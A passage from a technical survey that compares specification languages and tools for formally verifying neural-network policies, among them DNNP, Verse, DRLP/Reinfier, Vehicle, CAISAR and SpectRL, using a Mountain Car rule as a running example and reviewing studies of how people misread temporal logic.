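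Ordinary Python would raise an error at `x`, which has no value, and operator overloading alone could not handle `low <= x <= high`. DNNP accepts both because it has its own property parser. That parser doesn't cover all of Python. For example, DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* lists star expressions, which unpack a list, as not yet supported.

If the network takes rescaled inputs, the property can import the training code's scaling function and apply it to `low` and `high`. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, the script loads a dataset of clothing images, normalises one image, and requires the network to give every image within distance ε of it the same class. `Parameter` objects let the user choose the image and ε on the command line.

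This freedom also makes a property harder to review, because its meaning depends on the imported code and data. Python doesn't check units, so a script that swaps position and velocity still runs.

DNNV then works in four steps:

1. It simplifies the network. For example, it merges a batch-normalisation layer into the layer before it, which lets verifiers without support for batch normalisation handle the network.
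2. It reduces the property to a form that the chosen verifier accepts. If the verifier only handles robustness, DNNV adds layers to the end of the network that classify each output as a violation or not. The new property requires that this class never be "violation".
3. It translates both into the verifier's format and runs the verifier.
4. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm the violation.

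Shriver and colleagues report that this raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. DNNV's *Examples* points to a DNNP version of the ACAS Xu benchmark.

Development seems to have stopped or slowed a lot. *Recent Releases of dnnv*, a page on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, dates DNNV's version 0.5.1 to spring 2022 at the latest. The index's *Recent Releases of dnnf* dates the latest release of DNNF, a companion tool that also reads DNNP, to later that year. The 13 verifiers in the 2021 paper do not include Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which later work on policies has relied on. DNNP's early advantage over VNN-LIB was its support for several inputs and outputs, but this advantage has narrowed since Roy and colleagues added such support to VNN-LIB 2.0.

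### Verse: reading the program that makes the decisions

*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same technique to an agent's program as well as its safety property. Several agents share a map. Each has decision logic written in a subset of Python, such as "change track if another drone is close", and a simulator that computes its motion. Safety properties are `assert` statements.

Verse turns the decision logic into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines a finite set of modes, such as "cruise" and "change lane", with continuous motion in each mode. An `if` condition becomes a guard, a condition for switching modes, and the assignments below it define the new mode. An expression such as `any(... for other in others)` becomes an "or" over all the agents. Verse then computes reachable sets up to a time limit and checks every `assert` against them.

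The operators `and`, `or` and `not` work normally because Verse reads the source code. The grammar that Li and colleagues published also includes functions, comparisons and basic arithmetic, but no loop statements.

The same code can mean different things in Verse and in Python. In an example with two drones on stacked tracks, two consecutive `if` statements check whether another drone is close on the same track. The first sets the next mode to "move down" and the second sets it to "move up". Python would execute both, and the second assignment would overwrite the first. Verse treats them as alternatives and explores both. It finds that moving down can lead to a collision, although Python would never leave the drone in that mode.

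*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same library, gives it a formal semantics and proves that the runs of a scenario correspond exactly to those of its automaton. The proof takes the guards and assignments as given, so it does not cover the step that extracts them from Python. The library also checks that the decision logic reads only variables that the agent's sensor supplies, and that the map permits the mode changes.

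A neural policy can be part of the simulator, as in the paper's drones. The running rule then needs the last action as a state variable, here called `push`, with −1 for left:

```python
assert not (ego.position >= -0.60 and ego.position <= -0.40 and
            ego.velocity >= 0.03 and ego.velocity <= 0.07 and
            ego.push < 0), "Pushes left on the valley floor"
```

Like the temporal-logic formula, this covers only states that the car can reach from its starting positions.

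The precision of the reachable set depends strongly on how the user models the policy's decisions. Li and colleagues tested a controller that reads its input 100 times per second. When the simulator handled the readings internally, the reachable set after one second was 1.21 times as wide as the initial set. When each reading was a separate transition in the automaton, it was 105 times as wide, because Verse approximates the set again at every transition. The first method also loses accuracy if a small change in the state can change the action abruptly, as in Mountain Car, which has three possible pushes.

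Verse checked a seven-car scenario in 90 seconds on a laptop. It is fast partly because it stores reachable sets as boxes, which ignore how variables depend on each other. On a gearbox benchmark, its final set was 1,915 times as wide as the initial one, while the final sets from two other tools were about 18 times and 2 times as wide. Its two main engines for black-box simulators are statistical, so their results are weaker than a strict proof.

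### DRLP: a script in three segments

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang et al., posted October 2024, revised February 2025) describes Reinfier, a tool that checks DRLP scripts on a trained policy, and Reintrainer, a training method that uses the same scripts.

A DRLP script has up to three segments. The first assigns variables and may contain ordinary Python code. The second starts with `@Pre` and contains the precondition, and the third starts with `@Exp` and contains the expected behaviour. Reinfier's documentation lists five reserved names: `x` for the network's input, `y` for its output, `x_size` and `y_size` for their sizes, and `k` for the depth.

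`x` and `y` are matrices with k rows, one for each decision. `x[0]` is the first state, and `x[0][1]` is the second number in that state. The table goes through the paper's sample safety script for a system with two state features and one continuous action. The last column shows what would happen if Python ran each line with `x` and `y` as ordinary NumPy arrays.

| Line | Meaning in DRLP | In ordinary Python |
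|---|---|---|
| `_a = [0,1]` | Check the property once with a = 0 and once with a = 1 | Works |
| `@Pre` | The precondition starts here | Syntax error, because `@` must come before a function or class |
| `[[-1]*2]*k <= x <= [[1]*2]*k` | Both features are between −1 and 1 at every step | Error, because of the hidden "and" |
| `[a]*2 == x[0]` | Both features start at a | Error, because only `_a` has a value |
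| `for i in range(0,k-1):` | For every step except the last: | Works |
| `Implies(y[i] > [0], x[i]+0.5 >= x[i+1] >= x[i])` | After a positive action, each feature rises by at most 0.5 | Error, because Python has no `Implies` |
| `Implies(y[i] <= [0], x[i]-0.5 <= x[i+1] <= x[i])` | After any other action, each feature falls by at most 0.5 | The same error |
| `@Exp` | The expected behaviour starts here | Syntax error |
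| `y >= [[-2]]*k` | The action is at least −2 at every step | Works, but Python discards the result |

Python can execute only the first of DRLP's three segments. The other two borrow Python's notation, but ordinary Python tools such as debuggers cannot run them. Yang and colleagues call DRLP a "Python-embedded" language, which fits only the first segment.

Lines within a segment are joined by an implicit "and". For "or", the writer uses a block that starts with `with orange:`, where "orange" combines "or" and "range". A loop that starts with `for i in range(0, k):` requires its contents to hold at every step, while `for i in orange(0, k):` requires them to hold at one or more steps. "Always" and "eventually" therefore differ by a single letter, which a reader can easily miss. If an `orange` loop contains two lines, both must be true at the same step, because the lines inside each pass are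 still joined by "and".

The running rule needs an "or", because "the policy does not push left" means that at least one other action has a higher score. Following the published grammar, it could look like this:

```
@Pre
x_size = 2
y_size = 3
[-0.60, 0.03] <= x[0] <= [-0.40, 0.07]
@Exp
with orange:
    y[0][1] > y[0][0]
    y[0][2] > y[0][0]
```

This is the reverse of the VNN-LIB query, which described a violation and joined its two comparisons with "and". DRLP's grammar has no `argmax`, so the writer still has to translate actions into scores and decide how to treat ties.

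The line with the bounds compares the lists element by element, as NumPy does. In DRLP, `[-0.60, 0.03] <= [-0.50, 0.00]` is false because the velocity, 0.00, is below its lower bound of 0.03. With ordinary Python lists the same comparison is true, because Python compares the first elements and moves on to the second only if the first are equal.

The order of the bounds also matters. Yang and colleagues print the position range as [−0.40, −0.60] in their summary of the benchmark properties, but give it correctly elsewhere. No position is both at least −0.40 and at most −0.60, so a script with the bounds in that order would apply to no states, and every policy would satisfy it.

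### One script, many properties

A variable whose name starts with an underscore holds a list of values, and Reinfier checks every combination. With `_b = [2,3]` and `_c = [4,5]`, one script produces four properties. This shortens the script but doesn't reduce the computation, since three variables with ten values each produce 1,000 properties to check.

Reinfier passes the checks to an existing tool, which can be DNNV, Marabou (an SMT-based verifier) or Verisig (a reachability tool). Reinfier uses k-induction by default, but the user can choose bounded model checking or reachability analysis instead. It returns a verdict, the depth it reached and, if the property fails, a counterexample.

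### Searching for the point where a property stops holding

A verdict of "falsified" does not show how far a policy is from meeting its requirement. Yang and colleagues therefore let the writer turn the script into a template by leaving a number unspecified. Reinfier then searches for breakpoints, the values of that number at which the verdict changes.

For example, the writer could replace the lowest velocity in the running rule with a variable `v`. Suppose the rule fails for v = 0 and holds for v = 0.07. The search could continue like this:

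1. Reinfier tries the midpoint, 0.035. The rule fails, with a counterexample at velocity 0.041.
2. Every region that starts at or below 0.041 contains this counterexample, so the search moves its lower end to 0.041 instead of 0.035.
3. Reinfier tries the new midpoint, 0.0555. If the rule holds, this becomes the upper end.
4. The search continues until the two ends are closer than the chosen precision.

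The result is the lowest velocity from which the rule holds. If the template has several open numbers, Reinfier tries values for all but the last at fixed intervals and uses this faster search for the last one. Every step needs a full verification run.

The fast search works only if the verdict changes once between the two ends. If a property fails, then holds, then fails again, the verdict is the same at both ends and the search stops immediately. Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they mapped robustness properties of Aurora, the policy that adjusts a sender's data rate. The property held in a central zone and failed in the zones on either side. Stepping at fixed intervals can find both changes if the steps are small enough.

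Another result for Aurora shows how much a breakpoint can add. One property requires Aurora to lower its rate when latency is near its minimum but many packets are lost. Reinfier falsified the original version, which applied from a send ratio of 2, where the sender transmits two packets for every one that arrives. With the lower bound left open, the breakpoint was 50.11, so the policy is certain to lower its rate only when about 98% of packets are lost.

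Yang and colleagues also use breakpoints to check whether a policy behaves intuitively, for example whether heavier packet loss makes it more likely to lower its rate. A policy passes if the search finds at most one breakpoint. Aurora passed all four of these tests, but at least one of them, the test on packet loss, was impossible to fail. Raising the lower bound on the send ratio only removes states from the precondition, so once the property holds, it holds at every higher bound, and there can be at most one breakpoint. The only informative result of that test is the breakpoint's position.

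### Turning the script into a training signal

Reintrainer uses the same DRLP scripts to change the rewards during training. It repeats three stages:

1. **Train.** The policy trains for a while. Whenever it violates a property, Reintrainer lowers the reward for that step.
2. **Verify.** Reinfier checks the properties. If it proves all of them and the policy has stopped improving, training ends. Otherwise, Reintrainer measures the gap between the required value and the nearest breakpoint. If the output has to be above 0 and the policy only guarantees that it is above −5, the gap is 5.
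3. **Interpret.** Reinfier measures how strongly each input affects the output near the edges of the property's region. These measurements set the weights for the next round of penalties.

The penalty grows with the gap and with how deep the state lies inside the region where the property applies. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with the running rule. A car at position −0.41 is almost out of the region, so a push to the left there costs less than one at −0.50. For velocity, the upper bound of 0.07 is also the environment's limit, so a car can leave the region only by slowing down to 0.03. The depth therefore rises all the way to 0.07. If both inputs have equal weight, their formulas give these values:

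| Position | Velocity | Depth in position | Depth in velocity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| −0.50 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The depth depends on where the writer drew the boundaries. It does not measure how much momentum the car loses by pushing left.

For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer also passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps. Yang and colleagues use a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell to argue that the penalties do not change which policy is best. The theorem covers bonuses that equal the change in some function of the state, but the penalties fit this form only approximately because they also depend on whether the action breaks the property.

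If the policy with the highest reward breaks the rule, penalties that do not change which policy is best cannot make training favour a safe one. Training then yields a safe policy only if the penalties do change which policy is best, or if training ends with a policy that is not the best. The safety guarantee comes from the verification stage, which can reject a policy however it was trained.

### Results on six tasks

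Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with ordinary training and with Trainify, the box-based method of Jin and colleagues. Besides Mountain Car and Cart-pole, the tasks were Pendulum (swing a pendulum upright), B1 and B2 (steer two small mathematical systems into a target region), and Tora (stabilise a cart on a spring). The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes and the verdict on each task's property. The Trainify column uses its original settings.

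| Task | Ordinary training | Trainify | Reintrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −103.82, fails | −103.81, fails | −101.92, proved |
| Cart-pole | 500, fails | 500, fails | 500, proved |
| Pendulum | −142.90, proved | −328.86, proved | −132.88, proved |
| B1 | −122.00, proved | −122.00, proved | −119.14, proved |
| B2 | −20.85, proved | −23.72, proved | −20.77, proved |
| Tora | −50, fails | −50, fails | −50, proved |

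Reintrainer's policies satisfied every property, while ordinary training and Trainify each failed on three tasks. The evidence that Reintrainer improves reward is weaker. Yang and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the others in all cases, but all three methods tie on Cart-pole and Tora. On Pendulum, Reintrainer leads ordinary training by about 10 points, but the standard deviation between episodes is about 86.

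Yang and colleagues also repeated the Pendulum experiment 20 times with different kinds of penalty. The full method averaged −144.79 and ordinary training −146.53, a difference well within the variation between runs. A fixed penalty for every violation did worse, at −153.65, so grading the penalties seems to help. Adding the weights from the interpretation stage made the result worse, which they attribute to the short training time on this task.

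The proofs lengthen training, from 197 to 878 seconds on Mountain Car and about 15-fold on Tora, but hardly at all on B1. A proof for the final policy also doesn't make training safe. On Pendulum, Reintrainer's policy violated the property 400 times during training, compared with 68 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the property is meant to push the policy towards a more upright pendulum. Such violations would matter more on a physical robot.

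### Is the syntax really easier?

Besides their complaint that solver formulas resemble pseudocode, which they extend to ACTL, Yang and colleagues object to three existing tools:

- **Trainify** claims to use the temporal logic ACTL, but its code contains hard-coded conditions and does not parse ACTL formulas. ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools, also notes that the input seems to be hard-coded in Python.
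- **whiRL** makes users write properties through the programming interface of a neural-network verifier, which has no functions for reinforcement learning.
- **Verisig** uses hybrid-system models, which they consider hard to read.

Anyone can check some of these points, such as whether a tool accepts properties as separate text files. DRLP does, so users can reuse a property without editing the verifier's code. It also has notation for steps and depth, which DNNP lacks.

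Yang and colleagues say DRLP is easier to read and write than whiRL and another tool, UINT. They cite an encoding mistake behind one of whiRL's Aurora results as a reason to prefer concise syntax. But they report no test in which people read or wrote properties in both DRLP and another language. The familiar syntax could also mislead experienced Python programmers, who may assume that lists, loops and comparisons work as they normally do.

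## What does a separate language with its own types or task operators offer?

DNNP and DRLP look like Python but differ from it in ways the reader has to remember. A language with its own grammar avoids this confusion and can have features that Python lacks. Vehicle adds types that record the size of every array, and a compiler that converts physical units into the network's inputs. SpectRL adds operators for building tasks from smaller ones.

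### The running rule in Vehicle

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe a functional language, in which a specification is a list of definitions instead of a series of commands. Suppose the training code rescaled position and velocity to the range from 0 to 1. Following the published examples, the running rule could look like this:

```
type State = Tensor Rat [2]
position = 0
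velocity = 1

type Scores = Tensor Rat [3]
left = 0
idle = 1
right = 2

@network
policy : State -> Scores

normalise : State -> State
normalise x = [ (x ! position + 1.2) / 1.8,
                (x ! velocity + 0.07) / 0.14 ]

crossing : State -> Bool
crossing x = -0.60 <= x ! position <= -0.40 and
             0.03 <= x ! velocity <= 0.07

pushesLeft : State -> Bool
pushesLeft x = let y = policy (normalise x) in
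  y ! left >= y ! idle and y ! left >= y ! right

@property
neverLeft : Bool
neverLeft = forall x . crossing x => not (pushesLeft x)
```

`Tensor Rat [2]` is an array of two rational numbers, and `x ! position` picks one of them. The `@network` line gives only the policy's type, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. All the numbers in `crossing` are in the environment's own units, so someone who knows the task but not the network can check them.

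The size of an array is part of its type, so the type-checker rejects the out-of-range index in `x ! 2` before any solver runs. Like Python, it doesn't check units, so it accepts a script that swaps position and velocity. The input and output of `normalise` also have the same type, as in the published example. Someone who forgets to rescale the input and writes `policy x` therefore gets no error, and the query covers the wrong region.

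### From physical units to solver inputs

Daggitt and colleagues describe the compiler in their paper on VNN-LIB queries. For the running rule, it works like this:

1. **Negate the rule.** The compiler turns the rule into a search for a violation, which VNN-LIB users have to do by hand.
2. **Introduce variables for the network.** The compiler replaces the call `policy (normalise x)` with new variables X for the network's inputs and Y for its outputs. It records that X₀ = (position + 1.2) / 1.8 and X₁ = (velocity + 0.07) / 0.14.
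3. **Solve for the physical quantities.** The equations give position = 1.8 X₀ − 1.2 and velocity = 0.14 X₁ − 0.07.
4. **Substitute.** The compiler puts these expressions into the remaining conditions. The variable x disappears, and only the network's inputs and outputs remain.

The resulting assertions are equivalent to these:

```
(assert (>= (- (* 1.8 X[0]) 1.2) -0.60))
(assert (<= (- (* 1.8 X[0]) 1.2) -0.40))
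(assert (>= (- (* 0.14 X[1]) 0.07) 0.03))
(assert (<= (- (* 0.14 X[1]) 0.07) 0.07))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[2]))
```

If the solver finds a violation at X₀ = 0.4 and X₁ = 0.9, Vehicle uses the same equations to report a car at position −0.48 with velocity 0.056.

The running rule needs only one query, because its violation joins two comparisons with "and". A violation of "the policy must push right" joins two comparisons with "or", so the compiler can write one query for each, and the rule fails if either query has a solution. The newer compiler puts alternatives in the same query if they lead to the same solution for the physical quantities. The ten ACAS Xu properties compile to 42 queries in total, in about half a second.

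The compiler also merges duplicate copies of the network when its equations imply that their inputs are equal. If a specification mentions `policy x` twice, a direct translation contains two copies, which can make solving exponentially slower.

Vehicle can't translate every specification. As in a VNN-LIB query, a property can't put "there is" inside "for every", or the reverse. The compiler must also be able to solve the equations in step 3. If a Mountain Car network took the square of the velocity as its input, a compiler that solves only linear equations would stop with an error. Some specifications are more than 300 lines long, so Vehicle uses its type-checker to identify which part caused the problem.

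### The dispute with DNNP and CAISAR

Daggitt and colleagues argue that two earlier languages, DNNP and the language of the CAISAR platform, avoid most of this work. By their account, these languages rely on templates or accept only formulas that map directly onto what a verifier supports. They say that this has three consequences:

- The variables in a property must go into the network almost unchanged, so a property generally can't include the rescaling step.
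- Writers can't use quantifiers freely.
- A property can call only one network, and only once.

Cordeiro and colleagues also say that DNNP lacks strong typing and quantifiers. The claim about quantifiers is too broad, since DNNP has `Forall`. The complaint about rescaling applies only to some properties. A DNNP script can apply the training code's scaling function to the bounds of a region, which is enough for the running rule. But if a condition combines the network's output with unscaled inputs, the formula itself has to change. DNNP's last known release was in 2022, so its developers have probably not addressed these points.

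CAISAR has changed more. The criticism cites Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, who presented a platform still under active development. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe a version that supports rescaling, several networks, and properties in which one network feeds another. Its properties are in WhyML, the typed language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. With the scaling function `rescale` defined elsewhere, the running rule could look like this:

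```
goal never_left:
  let nn = Model.read_model "policy.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    .- 0.60 .<= x[0] .<= .- 0.40 ->
    0.03 .<= x[1] .<= 0.07 ->
    let y = nn @@ (Vector.mapi x rescale) in
    y[0] .< y[1] \/ y[0] .< y[2]
```

The symbol `@@` applies the network, and `\/` means "or". In CAISAR the array's length is a condition, whereas in Vehicle it is part of the type. If CAISAR can't determine the length, it can't handle the "for every" quantifier.

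Vehicle rewrites the property to fit the network, while CAISAR changes the network instead. It adds the rescaling to the network as extra operations, so the new network takes inputs in physical units. If a property involves two networks, CAISAR merges them into one. Verifiers can then keep their query format, but they must support the extra operations, and the network they check is not the file that is deployed.

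Alberti and colleagues measured the cost on ten ACAS Xu properties:

| Verifier | Original queries | Queries in physical units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | Settled all 10 | Same answer on 7, crashed on 3 |
| PyRAT | Proved 6, ran out of time on 4 | Proved 2, ran out of time on 8 |
| maraboupy, a Python interface to Marabou | Settled 7 correctly, ran out of time on 2, gave 1 false counterexample | Ran out of time on 6, gave 4 false counterexamples |

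Marabou itself couldn't read the altered networks. The false counterexamples may come partly from rounding, because CAISAR writes specifications in double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. The researchers also found an inconsistency between Marabou and its Python interface and reported it to the developers. They noticed the errors because CAISAR can send one property to several verifiers and compare the answers. Vehicle, as Daggitt and colleagues described it in 2024, used only Marabou.

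CAISAR also supports properties of several networks that its verifiers did not prove in two tests. In one test, one network's output was another's input, and no verifier proved the property within an hour. In the other, which compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier ran out of time.

Embedding the language in Python also has advantages, since engineers already have Python installed and a property can import the scaling function that the policy uses. In Vehicle and CAISAR, the writer has to copy the scaling into the specification. If someone later retrains the policy with a different scaling and forgets to update the copy, the next proof covers the wrong region. Vehicle makes adoption easier by installing like any Python package and offering a Python interface, but engineers still have to learn its specification language.

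Much of Vehicle's advantage comes from its compilation algorithm, which doesn't depend on the language's syntax. A Python library could build the same formulas by redefining operators, as Z3's interface does, and pass them to the same algorithm. Roy and colleagues have also moved some type-checking into VNN-LIB 2.0, so it applies to queries produced from any language. Its rules forbid even safe conversions between number types, so a query can't add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one. A separate language can still report errors using the terms in the writer's specification, and reviewers don't have to inspect imported Python code.

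### From a network property to a proof about the whole system

Vehicle can pass a proved property to Agda, the proof-checking language that Roy and colleagues used for VNN-LIB 2.0. In *Vehicle*, an earlier paper on the same tool, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a car on a straight road. The road is 6 units wide, so the car must stay within 3 units of the centre. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways and can change by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network takes the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀ and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

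The proof in Agda needs one fact about the network: if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then c + 2s₁ − s₀ is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The car's equations show why this is enough. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are consecutive positions and w is the latest change in the wind, then:

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w

Replacing the positions p₁ and p₀ on the right with the sensor readings changes the result by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The distance from the centre is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3. If two consecutive positions are on the road, the next one is too, and by induction so is every later position, however long the run.

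Marabou proves the fact about the network, and Agda checks the induction. The network has more than 20,000 nodes, too many to represent efficiently in Agda, so Agda treats it as an unknown function with the proved property. Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. Whenever Agda rechecks the proof, Vehicle compares the stored hash with that of the current file. If someone has retrained the network, the proof fails. Otherwise, Marabou doesn't have to run again.

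Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task is a toy problem and the network is much larger than it needs to be. The proof relies on Marabou's answer, which Agda doesn't check. The proof also treats the network as a function on exact numbers, and the three error terms add up to exactly 3, so the calculation leaves no room for rounding errors in the deployed controller.

Vehicle can turn the same specification into a loss function, which training minimises. Training with this loss favours networks that satisfy the property but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that the loss function and the solver queries match the specification, but no such proof for the export to Agda.

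### Is verification a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on faster solvers and neglected languages. People often write a property once for training, again for the verifier and a third time for a proof about the whole system, and nothing guarantees that the versions agree. The paper lists five features that no single tool had in 2025. Its table, which also counts partial solutions, includes these three tools:

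| Feature | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise definition of what a specification means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translation between physical quantities and network inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Some support for closing the gap between the verified network and the one that runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs that a separate program can check | No | No | Yes |
| Training from the specification | Yes | No | No |

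CAISAR's newer version adds the translation from physical quantities. It is harder to ensure that the running network matches the verified one, because the order of floating-point additions can change the result and an ONNX file doesn't fix that order. The same file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines. Proof checking involves a different trade-off, between speed and exactness. Marabou's own proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while a checker written in another language uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

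The paper's ideal is one language for both the training code and its specification, with types that can express the properties. The paper acknowledges that existing Python tools have a large head start and that checking such types efficiently is difficult. In the short term, it favors keeping the existing tools and defining precisely what each one accepts and guarantees.

Several of them develop Vehicle, CAISAR or Marabou, so they have a stake in this agenda. The mismatches they describe are real, but CAISAR's results suggest better languages won't be enough on their own. Alberti and colleagues could state the properties they wanted, but the verifiers often could neither prove nor disprove them.

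### SpectRL: building a task from subtasks

Vehicle and CAISAR describe what a network computes, not what happens over a long run. SpectRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced, describes whole tasks. It has four constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `achieve b` | Reach a state where b is true |
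| `task ensuring b` | Complete the task, with b true at every step |
| `task1; task2` | Complete the first task, then the second |
| `task1 or task2` | Complete at least one of the two |

A Mountain Car task could require the car to climb the left slope and then drive to the flag, without ever touching the left wall:

```
(achieve left_slope; achieve flag) ensuring no_wall
```

Here `left_slope` means the position is at most −0.9 and the velocity is at least 0, `flag` means the position is at least 0.5, and `no_wall` means the position is above −1.2.

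Jothimurugan and colleagues turned such tasks into rewards. Their tool adds a memory of which subtasks the policy has completed and gives partial credit for progress. The trained policies completed each benchmark task at least 97% of the time, but this is a measured success rate and not a proof.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) translates a task into a graph instead. The points of the graph are regions of states, and each arrow is a reach-avoid subtask. The translation of the Mountain Car task starts with the smallest parts:

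1. Each `achieve` becomes a single arrow from a starting region to a goal region.
2. The semicolon joins the two arrows, so that the second starts where the first ends.
3. `ensuring` adds its condition to both arrows.

| Subtask | From | To | Condition throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The initial states | `left_slope` | `no_wall` |
| 2 | `left_slope` | `flag` | `no_wall` |

An `or` creates alternative paths through the graph. The graph has no cycles, so SpectRL can't express a task that requires moving back and forth between the two peaks forever.

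The intermediate regions must be chosen carefully. If `left_slope` had no condition on velocity, it would include a car at −1.15 moving left at 0.06. That car hits the wall at the next step whatever the policy does, so nobody could prove the second subtask for the whole region.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) added proofs to this approach. It also changed the definition so that a run only has to satisfy the specification up to some point in the run. A robot that reaches its goal and then hits a wall therefore passes, whereas it fails under the original definition, which applies `ensuring` to the entire run.

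The method trains a separate policy for each arrow, together with a function V that serves as a certificate. V is at most 1 in every starting state and at least some number λ in every bad state. Until the run reaches the goal, the expected value of V falls at every step. The chance that V ever reaches λ is then at most 1/λ, so λ = 4 guarantees success with a probability of at least 75%. The paper also proves a tighter bound, which for λ = 10 raises the guarantee from 90% to 91.8% in one example.

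They tested the method on a 3 × 3 grid of rooms. An agent has to get from the bottom-left room to the top-right one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. When they trained one policy for the whole journey, they could not prove any success probability. They then made the centre of each room an intermediate region and found a route of three subtasks that they could verify:

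| From | To | Proved success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Middle left | At least 72.3% |
| Middle left | Middle right | At least 61.5% |
| Middle right | Top right | At least 74.5% |

Multiplying the three bounds gives about 33%, which matches the 33.0% the paper reports for the whole journey. The true success rate may be much higher, since the runs shown in the paper never hit a wall.

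The original task was a single reach-avoid claim. The researchers chose the intermediate regions that divide it into subtasks, and SpectRL only let them write that division down. The guarantee also weakens quickly on longer routes. If ten subtasks each have a proved success probability of 90%, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 35%.

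## Do people read these specifications correctly?

Every notation depends on people at two points. Someone has to turn an intention into a formula or script, and someone, often a different person, has to read the result and decide whether it is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with temporal logics. The tests measure four different skills:

| Skill | Example with the running rule |
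|---|---|
| Recognising symbols | Knowing that G means "at every step" |
| Predicting behaviour | Seeing that a push to the left at velocity 0.02 doesn't violate G (crossing → ¬left), because the region starts at 0.03 |
| Writing a property | Turning the English rule into this formula |
| Judging the match with intent | Noticing that a policy can obey the rule and still never reach the flag |

Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another, so it matters which skill a study tested.

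### Reading and writing temporal logic

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment with students of Z, a specification language based on set theory. The students did best on symbols, which they interpreted correctly 89% of the time, compared with 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations.

For linear temporal logic (LTL), the most detailed evidence comes from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first round, 90 students helped generate the questions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants decided whether a trace satisfied a formula, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. The LTL researchers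 got 15% of the descriptions and 28% of the written formulas wrong, while students got 23–24% and 47% wrong.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to finite traces. Their table of wrong answers shows the same order of difficulty in every group:

| Group | People | Matching traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
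|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students trained in LTL, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students trained in LTL, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics, and some colleagues | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Novices before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Students in the same course after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the groups answered different sets of questions. Greenman and colleagues gave the symposium attendees only 15 minutes, so some of the experts' mistakes may be due to haste. Even so, a third of the formulas the experts wrote were wrong, and these formulas were much simpler than those for real systems.

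Both studies sort the mistakes into a catalogue of misconceptions. Several of them matter for policies:

- **A missing "always".** People write crossing → ¬left instead of G (crossing → ¬left). Without G, the formula applies only to the first step, when the car is still at rest, so every policy passes. In the first study, every writing question received at least one answer with a missing G.
- **"Until" without its second half.** People think that red U blue is true if the red light stays on forever and the blue one never comes on. When describing formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake.
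- **"Until" as a switch.** People assume that red has to go off when blue comes on, but red U blue allows both to be on.
- **"And" for "and then".** People write x ∧ y when they mean that y follows x, which requires X y.
- **"Next" that spreads.** Novices read X X X red as "red for the next three steps", but it only concerns the state three steps ahead.

### Two formulas that trained people get wrong

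One task asks for a formula for "Red is on exactly once". A common answer is:

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

The formula can be true even if red comes on more than once, although it seems to mean that red comes on at some point and stays off from the next step onwards. For example, it is true of a trace in which red is on only at steps 1 and 3, because red is on at step 3 and off at every later step.

People who write this formula seem to assume that F refers to the first red state, but it can refer to any red state. On infinite traces, a correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires red to be off before that state. In the later study, 14 people gave the wrong answer, including researchers at the symposium, who made this mistake in eight of their answers. The 2022 study found the same assumption among the researchers who took part, and Greenman and colleagues found it in a published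 robotics paper.

The other formula is difficult to read:

G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))

On an infinite trace, the formula means that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. A finite trace satisfies the formula only if red is never on, because each red state requires another two steps later, which is impossible for the last red state. Seven answers missed this, one of them from the symposium. One participant who had to interpret the formula for finite traces gave the infinite-trace meaning and added that the trace must have at least three states.

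### Fixed sentences with a formal meaning

Property specification patterns let people avoid writing such formulas. Dwyer and colleagues collected properties that recur in practice and gave each a fixed form with a translation into temporal logic. The writer picks a pattern and fills in the blanks. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, use these wordings, among others:

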